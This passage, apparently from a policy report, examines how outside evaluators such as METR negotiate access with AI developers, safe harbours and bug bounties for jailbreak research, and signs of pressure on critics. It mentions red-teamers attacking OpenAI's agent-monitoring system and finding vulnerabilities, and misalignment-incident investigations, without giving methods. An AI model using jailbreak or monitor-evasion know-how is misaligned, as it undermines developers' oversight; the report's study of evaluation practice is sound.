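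The disagreement is partly about what independence means. METR is financially independent of the companies it assesses. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The $400,000 in credits is less than 1% of that, so METR could have afforded to pay for them.

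The evaluator could not have obtained the transcripts anywhere else. A reader commenting on the *Frontier Risk Report* summary similarly wrote that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That may be less true after a public incident, when a company wants someone credible to examine what went wrong. Evaluators could then ask for better terms.

METR's own rules also limit what its staff can say. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model may know about its capabilities or which company made it. They refer to it by an animal codename. Staff may comment on a developer using only public information. They can point out that its safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but sweeping claims about what companies' models can't do should be left to official communications.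 METR also warns staff against confirming that it lacks access to something, since that reveals information by elimination.

These rules probably go further than a contract would, but they may help METR negotiate, because a company that trusts an evaluator with secrets has less reason to demand a veto. Companies do have some reason to worry, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Because of the rules, outsiders can also infer very little when METR's staff don't criticise a company.

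Developers have continued to work with METR after unflattering reports. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and by early November it had reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It has published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October.

OpenAI let one employee each from METR and Redwood spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its own agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities, and OpenAI included METR in its embedded programme the following month. Both companies evidently tolerate some public criticism from their evaluators. It is still unknown whether they would tolerate a report that urged them to cancel a launch.

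METR labels each of its model evaluations either "Partnership" or "No company involvement", so readers can at least tell which ones depended on a developer's cooperation. Of the 15 listed, 12 are partnerships. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. METR needed nobody's approval to publish those three, but it could test only what the developers had already released.

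### Proposed standards

METR has negotiated its terms separately for each engagement, which smaller evaluators can't easily do. A common standard would help them, but existing proposals differ on how much access and freedom an evaluator should have.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) presents the developers' side. It describes what the association's members do or have considered, and doesn't claim to set a standard. The association wants assessors to exercise independent judgement and sees value in letting them choose their own methods, but most of its practical conditions apply to the assessor. Assessors should follow strict data-handling rules, keep to confidentiality agreements, and receive only the minimum information necessary. They must also show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any.

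The association does not specify who may publish the results, what a company may redact, or how long a review may take. It leaves both the protocols for sharing findings and the funding of assessments to future work. A company could therefore follow the association's advice and still keep a complete veto over publication.

Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. It is meant to secure minimum levels of access, independence and transparency for outside evaluations. METR's *Careers* page lists it among the standards METR has contributed to. Evaluators are well placed to write such a standard because they know which terms cause them trouble, but it helps only if developers agree to work under it.

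*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that auditors need deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a company's claims, whereas the developers' association wants assessors to have the minimum information necessary. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from audits of limited length to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. On that scale, a six-day investigation of seven agreed questions provides fairly weak assurance.

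METR drew similar lessons from its own work. After the pilot, it called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public. In July 2026, shortly before its investigation at OpenAI, it set out the questions that an investigation of a misalignment incident should answer, the access this might require, and how investigators should share their findings. The August terms covered most of the narrower questions about what the agents had done and why, but not the broader ones about training and wider patterns.

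Even without an agreed standard, an evaluator negotiating today could ask for a public report that no company can veto, as in the May pilot, and for the right to describe its terms, as in the August investigation. It could also ask for a deadline of 30 business days, the period the EU Code of Practice normally allows for research on released models. OpenAI has accepted all three terms, though never in the same contract.

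## Testing released models without the developer's permission

A researcher who wants to publish without the company's approval can wait until the model is released and test it as an ordinary customer. She signs no NDA, so no contract requires her to keep her findings secret. But she has to accept the terms of service, including a usage policy that prohibits some uses of the model. These rules limit how she can collect evidence, and the company can enforce them by closing her account.

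Models that anyone can download, like the Chinese ones METR evaluated without the developers' involvement, avoid much of this problem because a researcher can run them on her own computer and has no account to lose. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why so much outside testing has used Meta's Llama models.

### What the terms forbid

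Usage policies typically ban attempts to get past a model's safeguards or to obtain hate speech, misinformation or abusive images. Companies write these bans with abusers in mind, but researchers must also ask a chatbot for racist abuse to test whether it will produce any. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of the outside research that had uncovered flaws in AI models.

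The terms therefore make some criticisms harder to support than others. Anyone can ask an AI legal assistant ordinary questions and publish a list of the court rulings it invented, but they can hardly prove that its safeguards are weak without breaking the terms.

Terms can also discourage research on subjects that are awkward for the developer, such as copyright. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, changed its terms to threaten customers whose knowing copyright infringement cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A researcher who gets the tool to reproduce a copyrighted picture, to show that it can, might reasonably worry that the company would accuse her of infringement, even though the threat, read literally, doesn't apply to research.

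### Suspended accounts

Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and Midjourney was responsible for the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but they described the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors. Southen found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company may also block their credit card and email address.

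An account suspension can end more than one study, because researchers often need the same account for other work. In informal discussions, the paper's authors and their colleagues described waiting to see what happened to other researchers before starting their own studies, choosing milder topics, and sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts.

This is useful evidence of how a chilling effect works, but not of how common it is. The paper doesn't count the suspensions, and it describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. It also acknowledges that its discussions left out anyone too worried to do such research. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), a report on a workshop held that October, suggests that documented cases were still scarce. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for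 researchers, said there that real examples of chilled research would be very helpful in making the case.

### Legal risks in the United States

A researcher who breaks the terms of service can be sued for breach of contract, but two federal laws could expose her to more serious claims. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Companies can sue under it, though they generally have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Many violations are also crimes.

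In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using authorized access for a forbidden purpose. This should help a researcher who has a valid account and asks the model questions the developer forbids. It would help her less if she came back under another name after a ban, since the developer would have withdrawn its permission.

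In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also defines such research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", so it may not cover a study of racial bias.

The second law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Companies can sue under this law too, and a wilful violation for commercial gain can be a crime. A developer might argue that a model's safeguards are such measures, although most of them control what the model produces rather than who can use it.

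Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come from other fields. In a 2023 news report, for example, more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X for fear that Elon Musk would sue. In the closest AI example, the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI sought to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A company could make the same argument against a lone researcher, who would find it much harder to pay for a defence. Still, they name no safety researcher whom an AI developer has sued, so a researcher seems far more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit.

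### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or losing their accounts. Many software companies had already made such promises to people who looked for security flaws. Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to extend them to research on any flaw, including outputs that usage policies forbid, and proposed two separate commitments.

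In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue a researcher who follows its disclosure rules. It treats her testing as authorised and waives any conflicting terms. In return, she reports flaws promptly, avoids harming users, leaves other people's data alone, and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company can't waive the criminal law, so someone who generated illegal images to test a filter could still face prosecution.

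In a technical safe harbour, the company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise a researcher's account, and to restore the account if the company suspends it by mistake. A legal promise alone would have done little for Southen, since Midjourney could stop his research without going to court.

The paper compared seven developers' policies in early 2024.

| Developer | Legal promise to researchers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users some reasons | Has an appeals process |
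|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Security and some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Google** | None | No | Yes | No |
| **Anthropic** | Security only, at its discretion | Yes | No | No |
| **Inflection** | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Meta** | Security only, at its discretion | No | No | No |
| **Midjourney** | None | No | No | Yes |
| **Cohere** | Allows stress testing, with no explicit legal promise | No | No | No |

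The table records written policies, which can differ from practice. For example, Midjourney had an appeals process but also suspended the most researchers.

Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was that the company should not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith. They are probably right, because a company is most likely to doubt her motives when her findings embarrass it.

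For the technical safe harbour, the paper suggests letting universities and nonprofits vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, researchers could register their projects in advance, and an independent reviewer could hear appeals within a fixed time, such as 30 days. Both arrangements favour people with an institution behind them. Southen, an independent artist, might have found nobody to vouch for him, even though his is the only suspension the paper describes in detail.

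### What developers and officials have done since

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the researchers thought the scope was still ambiguous. In March 2024 they published an open letter, which more than 350 people signed. Their summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, says safe harbour promises should protect research "even when it exposes a company to criticism".

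Other developers did not follow quickly. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by some of the same authors, found that still no major developer had comprehensive protections. Many of them had promised the White House in 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to report problems.

Every three years, the Copyright Office recommends temporary exemptions from section 1201. In 2024 it refused to recommend one that researchers had requested for work on bias in generative AI. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the Office concluded that the obstacles came from companies' terms of service and safety guidelines, not from technical locks, so an exemption would not remove them. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes the Office's general counsel,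 Suzy Wilson, as saying that the decision was not a judgement on the research itself. The Office's reasoning is mildly reassuring because it suggests that section 1201 is not researchers' main obstacle.

The next round is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for supporters' evidence on ten proposed classes of exemption. The Office also intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so security researchers should keep theirs. New exemptions would start in October 2027. An exemption for AI research would still not prevent companies from closing researchers' accounts.

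Wilson suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to handle the issue. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre had already pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. Congress doesn't appear to have filled that gap since. In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice protects some independent evaluators who study systemic risks, but not every customer who finds a fault.

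Researchers also lacked an agreed way to report what they found. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that security testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but that he just wrote up AI flaws and posted the paper online. A flaw in one model can also affect every company that builds products on it, so it isn't obvious whom to tell first. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a "coordinated flaw disclosure" framework, with automated checks of reported flaws and a process for settling disputes over them.

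Longpre, Klyman and others developed these ideas in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which proposed a standard report form with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbour, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone a flaw affects.

In January 2026 the bug-bounty platform HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can choose to adopt. CyberScoop says it is meant to offer AI researchers protections similar to those in the Justice Department's policy. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service, promises not to sue over it or report the researcher, and agrees to confirm publicly that she acted in good faith if somebody else sues her.

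The statement is close to the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it doesn't mention account suspension. A researcher could argue that a company can't ban her for breaking terms it has waived. The protection also applies only to research that she reports to the company and uses mainly to promote security or safety. Southen's finding might not qualify, because it was about copying.

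Anthropic runs its bounties through HackerOne, but the public bounty policy it posted in May 2026 is much narrower. It excludes jailbreaks and harmful outputs, and protects only people who, in Anthropic's "sole determination", made a good-faith effort. The disclosure policy it replaced (Anthropic, 2026) had the same two limits. Anthropic's position on who judges good faith has hardly changed since the 2024 paper criticised it.

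### Three routes for one finding

Suppose a biologist with an ordinary Claude account finds a general way around the model's safeguards on biological weapons. Anthropic offers both an open reporting route and a private bounty, so she has three options.

If she publishes independently, she decides what to write and when, but she earns nothing, has probably broken the usage policy and may lose her account. Like the red teamer in the Osprey example, she should still publish only how often the safeguards failed, not the method.

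She can report the flaw through the open form for this kind of jailbreak on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. Jailbreaks are outside the scope of the public bounty, so she won't be paid and the bounty's safe harbour may not cover her, even though Anthropic invites her in the same policy to email such findings.

In its bounty policy, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also tells them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have "received written confirmation from us", and it sets no deadline for that confirmation. It is unclear whether this applies to a jailbreak reported by email. The researcher's report must also be unconditional to qualify for the safe harbour, and OpenAI requires the same of reports of security incidents. She therefore shouldn't make her report depend on permission to publish,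 though she can tell the company when she plans to publish.

Her third option is to apply to Anthropic's private bounty, which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak and provides free access for authorised testing. Participants must sign an NDA that bars them from disclosing "Any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent".

Participants in the private programme get free access to a copy of the latest model and safeguards already in public use, so an ordinary customer could find the same flaw and publish it while a participant had to stay silent. The private terms also contradict the spirit of Anthropic's public bounty, which promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. A private participant would need Anthropic's consent to warn OpenAI about the same jailbreak.

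Participants in these bounty programmes are not guaranteed payment. Anthropic decides what counts as a substantial jailbreak at its "sole criteria and discretion". In April 2026, OpenAI offered its full biological bounty, which was then $25,000, only to the first person whose jailbreak cleared all five test questions, with smaller awards at its discretion. Someone who came second could have received little or no money and still had the same duty of confidentiality.

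| Route | Access | Pay | Legal risk | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish independently** | Ordinary account, which the company may close | None | Highest, though a lawsuit is unlikely | Full, within the general law |
| **Report through an open policy** | Ordinary account, with no clear protection | Usually none for jailbreaks | Lower, but the safe harbour may not apply | Fairly wide, once the company agrees on timing |
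| **Join a private bounty** | Free access at Anthropic, for authorised tests | Up to $35,000 at Anthropic or $50,000 at OpenAI | Low while testing; breach of NDA if she publishes | Only with permission |

The biologist needs to decide whether to publish her jailbreak before she signs anything. If she publishes first, Anthropic may decide that the jailbreak is no longer new and refuse to pay. If she joins first, the NDA will probably cover it, even though she found it earlier, unless she gets a written exception.

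For a finding this dangerous, the open route followed by a public summary that omits the method would probably serve the public best. The private bounty makes more sense for someone who mainly wants the flaw fixed and has no wider criticism to make. Many researchers don't have this choice, because a study of political bias or copied artwork doesn't fit either company's biological bounty, and the public OpenAI safety bounty generally rewards only flaws that could cause real harm and have a specific fix.

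### Could a safe harbour shelter misuse?

Developers reasonably worry about these promises because monitoring systems cannot easily distinguish a terrorist trying to extract instructions for a weapon from a toxicologist doing the same. A terrorist can also claim to be doing research.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection under their safe harbour depends on how researchers behave, not on their job title. Anyone who breaks the law, harms users or ignores the disclosure rules loses the protection, and a court can later examine whether they did so. They also argue that the current rules discourage honest researchers from studying weaknesses that attackers exploit anyway.

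This answers the objection to a legal safe harbour fairly well, because a company gives up little by promising not to sue people who turn out to have acted in good faith. It is less convincing for accounts, because a company has to decide whether to block a dangerous request when the user makes it, and can't take back the answer if it later proves bad faith.

Advance registration is a better response to that problem. When the system flags an account, the company can check whether its owner has registered a project and whether the requests match it. If there is no registration, the company can suspend the account. If there is one but the company is still worried, it can suspend the account and explain its reasons to the researcher's institution, and the researcher can appeal. So even the technical safe harbour would let a company act quickly, as long as someone else could review the decision.

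Registration wouldn't stop a malicious researcher at a respected university, or a thief who stole a researcher's login details. The paper says that the trade-off needs more empirical study, and models have become considerably more capable since it was written. A developer could reasonably require registration for work on biological weapons and cyberattacks, where a single success could do great harm. The case for requiring it is much weaker when someone is testing for racial bias, bad medical advice or copied pictures.

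## Judging whether an engagement puts pressure on critics

A tester can have a narrow NDA, a right to publish and a safe harbour, and still have good reason to expect that she will lose the next project if she criticises the company. Contracts rarely mention such pressure, so anyone judging a programme also has to look at how the company treats the people in it. Pressure is coercive when a threat, or the use of someone's dependence, makes the consequences of criticism bad enough to distort what they say. Heated disagreement isn't coercive, and neither is a company's decision to ignore advice.

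### Threats, rewards and dependence

*Read the Belmont Report*, the US health department's online copy of a 1979 ethics code for research on people, defines coercion as "an overt threat of harm" that one person intentionally makes to get another to comply. It defines undue influence as the offer of an excessive or improper reward for the same purpose. A manager who tells a red teamer that publishing will end her contract is threatening her. If the manager instead offers her a $20,000 consultancy the week before she is due to testify about the company, that may be undue influence, especially if the work is worth far less.

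Dependence can silence people even when nobody threatens them or offers them anything. A chatbot rater who needs next month's work may keep quiet without being asked to. The Belmont Report partly covers her situation. It warns that an ordinarily acceptable inducement can become undue influence when the person is especially vulnerable, and that unjustifiable pressure usually comes from people in authority, particularly if they can impose sanctions. It also acknowledges that nobody can say exactly where persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

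Almost every paid job creates some dependence, so dependence alone isn't misconduct. It becomes coercive pressure when the company uses it to discourage criticism, for example if a supervisor answers a rater's complaint by mentioning how many people want her job. The public loses the same information whether workers stay silent because of dependence alone or because of threats, but a company can stop making threats immediately, whereas reducing dependence means changing how it hires and pays people.

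It is harder to judge a company that withholds something it never promised. The Belmont Report's examples of undue influence include a threat to withdraw health services to which a person is otherwise entitled, but no tester is entitled to a second project. A company could argue that it is free to choose its testers. That is reasonable if it chooses by skill or subject, but not if it would have invited a critic back had she published praise instead, because she then loses work over what she said. Outsiders can seldom tell directly whether this has happened, so they have to look for indirect evidence.

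### Which standards bind AI developers

The International Finance Corporation (IFC) is the World Bank Group member that invests in private companies. Its Performance Standard 1 requires clients to consult affected communities in a way that is "free of external manipulation, interference, coercion, or intimidation". Clients must also start consulting early, share relevant information beforehand and document the process. IFC (2018) separately rules out retaliation by clients, including threats and harassment, against people who voice opinions about the clients' activities.

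These rules apply to companies that take IFC money. They could help people living near a data centre that the IFC financed, but not a red teamer at a developer it doesn't finance. Clients don't always follow the rules. According to Inclusive Development International's *Stakeholder Engagement and Broad Community Support* (2026), nearly all complaints to the IFC's watchdog stem from a failure to engage constructively with communities. The group supports communities in such disputes, so it mostly sees engagements that went wrong. The IFC announced in April 2026 that it was developing a separate standard on stakeholder engagement.

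The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to all companies but have no legal force of their own. They call for "meaningful consultation" with people whom a business may harm. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies describe good engagement as two-way and in good faith, and since 2023 they have also said that companies should not retaliate against people who raise concerns about their products. These guidelines don't legally bind companies either, but governments that adhere to them, including those of the US and UK, must run an office that handles complaints. A tester could file a complaint there, and the office could offer mediation and publish a statement, but it could not order the company to do anything.

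The US regulations that grew out of the Belmont Report have legal force, mainly over research that the federal government funds or conducts. They protect the people whom researchers study. They would cover a red teamer if a federally funded university project interviewed her about her experience, but not while she was testing a model, because the model would then be the subject of study.

Developers therefore don't have to follow these standards when dealing with testers, but an outsider can still use them to judge an engagement. Their drafters were thinking of people with little choice, such as hospital patients, prisoners and villagers in the path of a dam. Most outside experts have more choice, so the same conduct by a developer puts less pressure on them than on a rater.

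### A check at four moments

| Moment | What to ask for | Sign of pressure | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before signing** | The message that came with the agreement, with its date and deadline | A day or two to sign, no chance to consult a lawyer, or a penalty for refusing | A late change to the launch date left everyone short of time |
| **During the work** | Attendance lists and minutes | The person who awards future work sits in, or objections are missing from the minutes | That person was the only one who could answer questions; the minutes record only decisions |
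| **At publication** | Successive drafts, with the company's requests and reasons | Cuts fall mainly on unfavourable passages | Those passages contained most of the details that could help an attacker |
| **Afterwards** | The next invitation list and the selection criteria | Critics disappear from the list | The next project needs other skills, or the critics declined |

What a person would lose by refusing to sign matters more than how long they have to decide. The Belmont Report lists "too little time for consideration" among the things that can undermine an informed choice, but even an extra month would not have helped the departing OpenAI employees who stood to lose their equity if they refused. A prospective tester can ask whether the company has ever accepted a tester who negotiated a change to the terms. If it never has, testers may have to sign the terms as written or leave, though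 perhaps nobody has asked for a change.

Minutes can hide dissent without containing anything false. "Members discussed the risks" could describe one polite question or a unanimous vote against the plan. A good record includes how many people objected and why, and the objectors can correct it before it circulates. Names are less important, and leaving them out may make people more candid.

When a company cuts passages from an evaluator's report before publication, the number of unfavourable passages it cut means little unless we also know how much of the draft was unfavourable. Suppose a company removes nine passages, eight of them unfavourable. That is suspicious if half of the draft was unfavourable, but if 80% of it was, random cuts would have removed about seven unfavourable passages anyway. The comparison should use the evaluator's own first draft, because evaluators sometimes soften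 a text before the company sees it, as METR's account of its drafting choices at OpenAI suggests.

### Three of ten and seven of ten

Suppose 20 people test a model. Ten write critical reports and ten write favourable ones. For the next round, the company invites back three of the critics and seven of the others.

Luck could explain this gap. If the company had picked ten names at random, without reading the reports, it would have picked three critics or fewer in 16,526 of the 184,756 possible draws, or about 9% of the time.

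With ten times as many testers and the same proportions, luck would produce such a gap less than once in a million draws. But a larger sample doesn't rule out other innocent explanations. Suppose the original 20 testers were ten biologists and ten lawyers, and the model was good at biology and poor at law. Seven biologists and three lawyers wrote favourable reports. The next project concerns biology, so the company invites all ten biologists and no lawyers. It has invited seven supporters and three critics without considering anyone's opinion, and the same could happen with 200 testers.

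How much an outsider should infer from the figures depends on what she believed beforehand. Suppose she thought that one company in five screens out critics, and that such a company would show a gap this large half the time. Out of 1,000 companies, 200 would screen, and 100 of those would show the gap. Of the 800 that don't screen, about 72 (9%) would show it by chance. So 100 of the 172 companies with the gap, or 58%, would be screening out critics. If innocent causes such as the biology project raised the rate among the other 800 from 9% to 25%, that share would fall to 100 out of 300, or a third. These starting figures are invented, but they show why three against seven is a good reason to ask questions but too weak to support an accusation.

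It is better to compare experts within the same specialty, such as critical biologists with favourable ones. The comparison should count invitations rather than attendance, since critics may decline to return. Whoever sorts the reports into critical and favourable should not know who was invited. Selection criteria that the company wrote down before reading the reports would help more than any of these measures.

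Equal re-invitation rates don't prove that a company puts no pressure on critics either. If testers expect it to drop critics, some will tone down their reports and end up in the favourable group. The company might then invite back seven out of ten testers from each group, because the only critics left are mild.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026. She had opposed the planned Adult Mode, which would let ChatGPT write erotic text. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, the company says that she sexually discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The sequence of events comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to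 Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

The fact that her dismissal followed an objection is weak evidence that the objection caused it, because a senior policy executive objects regularly and almost any dismissal would follow an objection. It would help to know when the colleague complained, whether the person who decided the case was also promoting Adult Mode, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints. The company has a decent reason to keep the file private, since it concerns a second employee, but outsiders then can't check its account. They could more easily find out what happened to others who objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that other employees had flagged risks too. If those employees kept their jobs and influence, the objection alone would be a poor explanation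 for her dismissal.

The three safety employees whom OpenAI fired that autumn had closer ties to outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Jasmine Wang said OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues add that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

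OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its information policies, and it did not link the firings to METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published specific reasons for them.

A written reason would be the most useful document, followed by the policy on sharing information as it stood during the investigation. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation then. If so, Korbak may not have broken any rule that existed at the time. He may also have made judgement calls that his managers found reckless, but an outsider can't tell without the documents.

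The law probably wouldn't have protected the three for sharing information with an outside group. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who thinks it probably shouldn't. That is a fair view of confidential information in general, but a lawful dismissal can still put pressure on other people. An employee assigned to help METR now has a reason to answer its questions as narrowly as possible. METR could look for this effect by comparing how quickly and fully OpenAI staff answered its questions before and after October.

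### Subpoenas to non-profit critics

In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to non-profit organisations that had criticised it. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven organisations. The recipients called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation. None was testing models for OpenAI, but an outside tester who later joins a campaign could be subpoenaed too.

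OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal battle with Elon Musk, who had sued over its conversion to a for-profit structure. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon said that one recipient, the policy group Encode, had sided with Musk early in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that OpenAI was not suing Encode and that delivery by a sheriff was standard procedure. In an earlier Decoder story, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said that the critics kept avoiding the question of who funded them.

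The text of each subpoena is the best test of this explanation. A request for records of money from Musk fits it well. But Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, says that OpenAI also demanded his group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, which have much less to do with funding. He was also an unlikely secret ally of Musk, since his group had called OpenAI "saintly in comparison" with Musk's own AI company. Litigators often ask for too much and accept less, however, so it matters whether OpenAI agreed to narrow its requests. Outsiders could also check whether it sent equally broad demands to groups with links to Musk that had never criticised it.

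A subpoena can do harm whatever its purpose. According to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news coverage of the case. He suggested that making an organisation uninsurable could constrain its speech as effectively as intimidation. His account doesn't show that OpenAI foresaw this effect, and the Belmont definition of coercion requires an intentional threat. But other small groups that read about the case will probably hesitate to criticise a company in litigation.

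The courts have not settled whether the demands were abusive. In August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI, for the time being, from seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*), but that ruling did not concern the non-profits. Musk's lawsuit failed in May 2026 because a jury found he had sued too late (Bennett and Holmes, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Unless an appeal revives the case, OpenAI would find it harder to give the same explanation for any new demand.

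Non-profits may also soften their criticism of OpenAI because they hope for a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, even if nobody at the foundation wants them to. The foundation has assets of about $130 billion and shares all but one of its board members with the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the foundation's size and structure, along with the subpoenas, have unsettled leaders of other charities. An ordinary grant isn't undue influence, but the foundation could reduce suspicion by publishing how many of its grants go to groups that have publicly criticised OpenAI.

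### The expert council's objection

OpenAI's council on well-being is a milder case. Its eight members unanimously opposed Adult Mode because they expected it to foster emotional dependence and thought minors would get around the restrictions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. One member told the company that it risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The worry about minors had a factual basis, since OpenAI's age detection had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. That could mean 12 million of its roughly 100 million weekly underage users.

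Members who talk to a company this bluntly don't seem afraid of it. There is no report that OpenAI threatened any of them. OpenAI is entitled to disregard the council's advice, because it describes the council's role as advising and posing questions. In early March the company postponed the launch indefinitely. It said it wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part, so the warning may have had some effect.

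Unanimity probably protected the members, since OpenAI couldn't drop the dissenters without dropping the whole council. A lone objector would be much easier to replace, so a split vote would be a better test of how the company treats dissent. Two of the four moments also remain unexamined. OpenAI has not said whether members could have announced the vote themselves. When it next renews the council, outsiders can compare the new list of members with the old one.

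### Raters who need the next assignment

Contract raters are probably under the most pressure, and there may be no record of it. Suppose a vendor gives a rater about 30 hours a week grading a medical chatbot. She tells her supervisor that the instructions reward confident answers, including wrong ones. The next month she gets four hours a week. The vendor says the developer has sent less work.

This may well be true, because developers finish projects and change priorities. If the hours of other raters with the same skills fell just as sharply, that supports the vendor's explanation. If most of them still get 25 hours, the vendor has to explain why hers fell so much further. The rater can't see the other raters' records, though US labour law generally lets her compare hours with colleagues if she is an employee.

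The UN and OECD standards expect companies to look for harm in their business relationships as well as in their own operations. Under those standards, it is a weak defence for the developer to say that the vendor employs the rater, though legally that is usually correct. A developer could require its vendors to report how many hours raters receive before and after they complain. The Belmont Report warns researchers against choosing people because they are easy to manipulate. A developer that moves rating work to places where people have few other job options should expect to hear fewer objections from them, even if its only aim is to save money.

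Even complete records would not show why some raters never complained. If 500 people grade medical answers for a year and none of them objects to an instruction, either the instructions are remarkably good or the raters are afraid to object. The vendor's files would look the same in both cases, so someone would have to survey the raters anonymously.

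## Measuring fear of criticism with surveys and interviews

An anonymous survey can pick up criticism that never reached a company's records. But a tester who is afraid to criticise the developer may also be afraid to admit it.

A crude survey question can produce a dramatic figure. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. But the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so an engineer who once stayed quiet about an inflated test score counts the same as one who stayed quiet about a danger. It also asked whether workers had ever done this, so the answers reveal little about how much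 criticism is withheld.

### Who should ask

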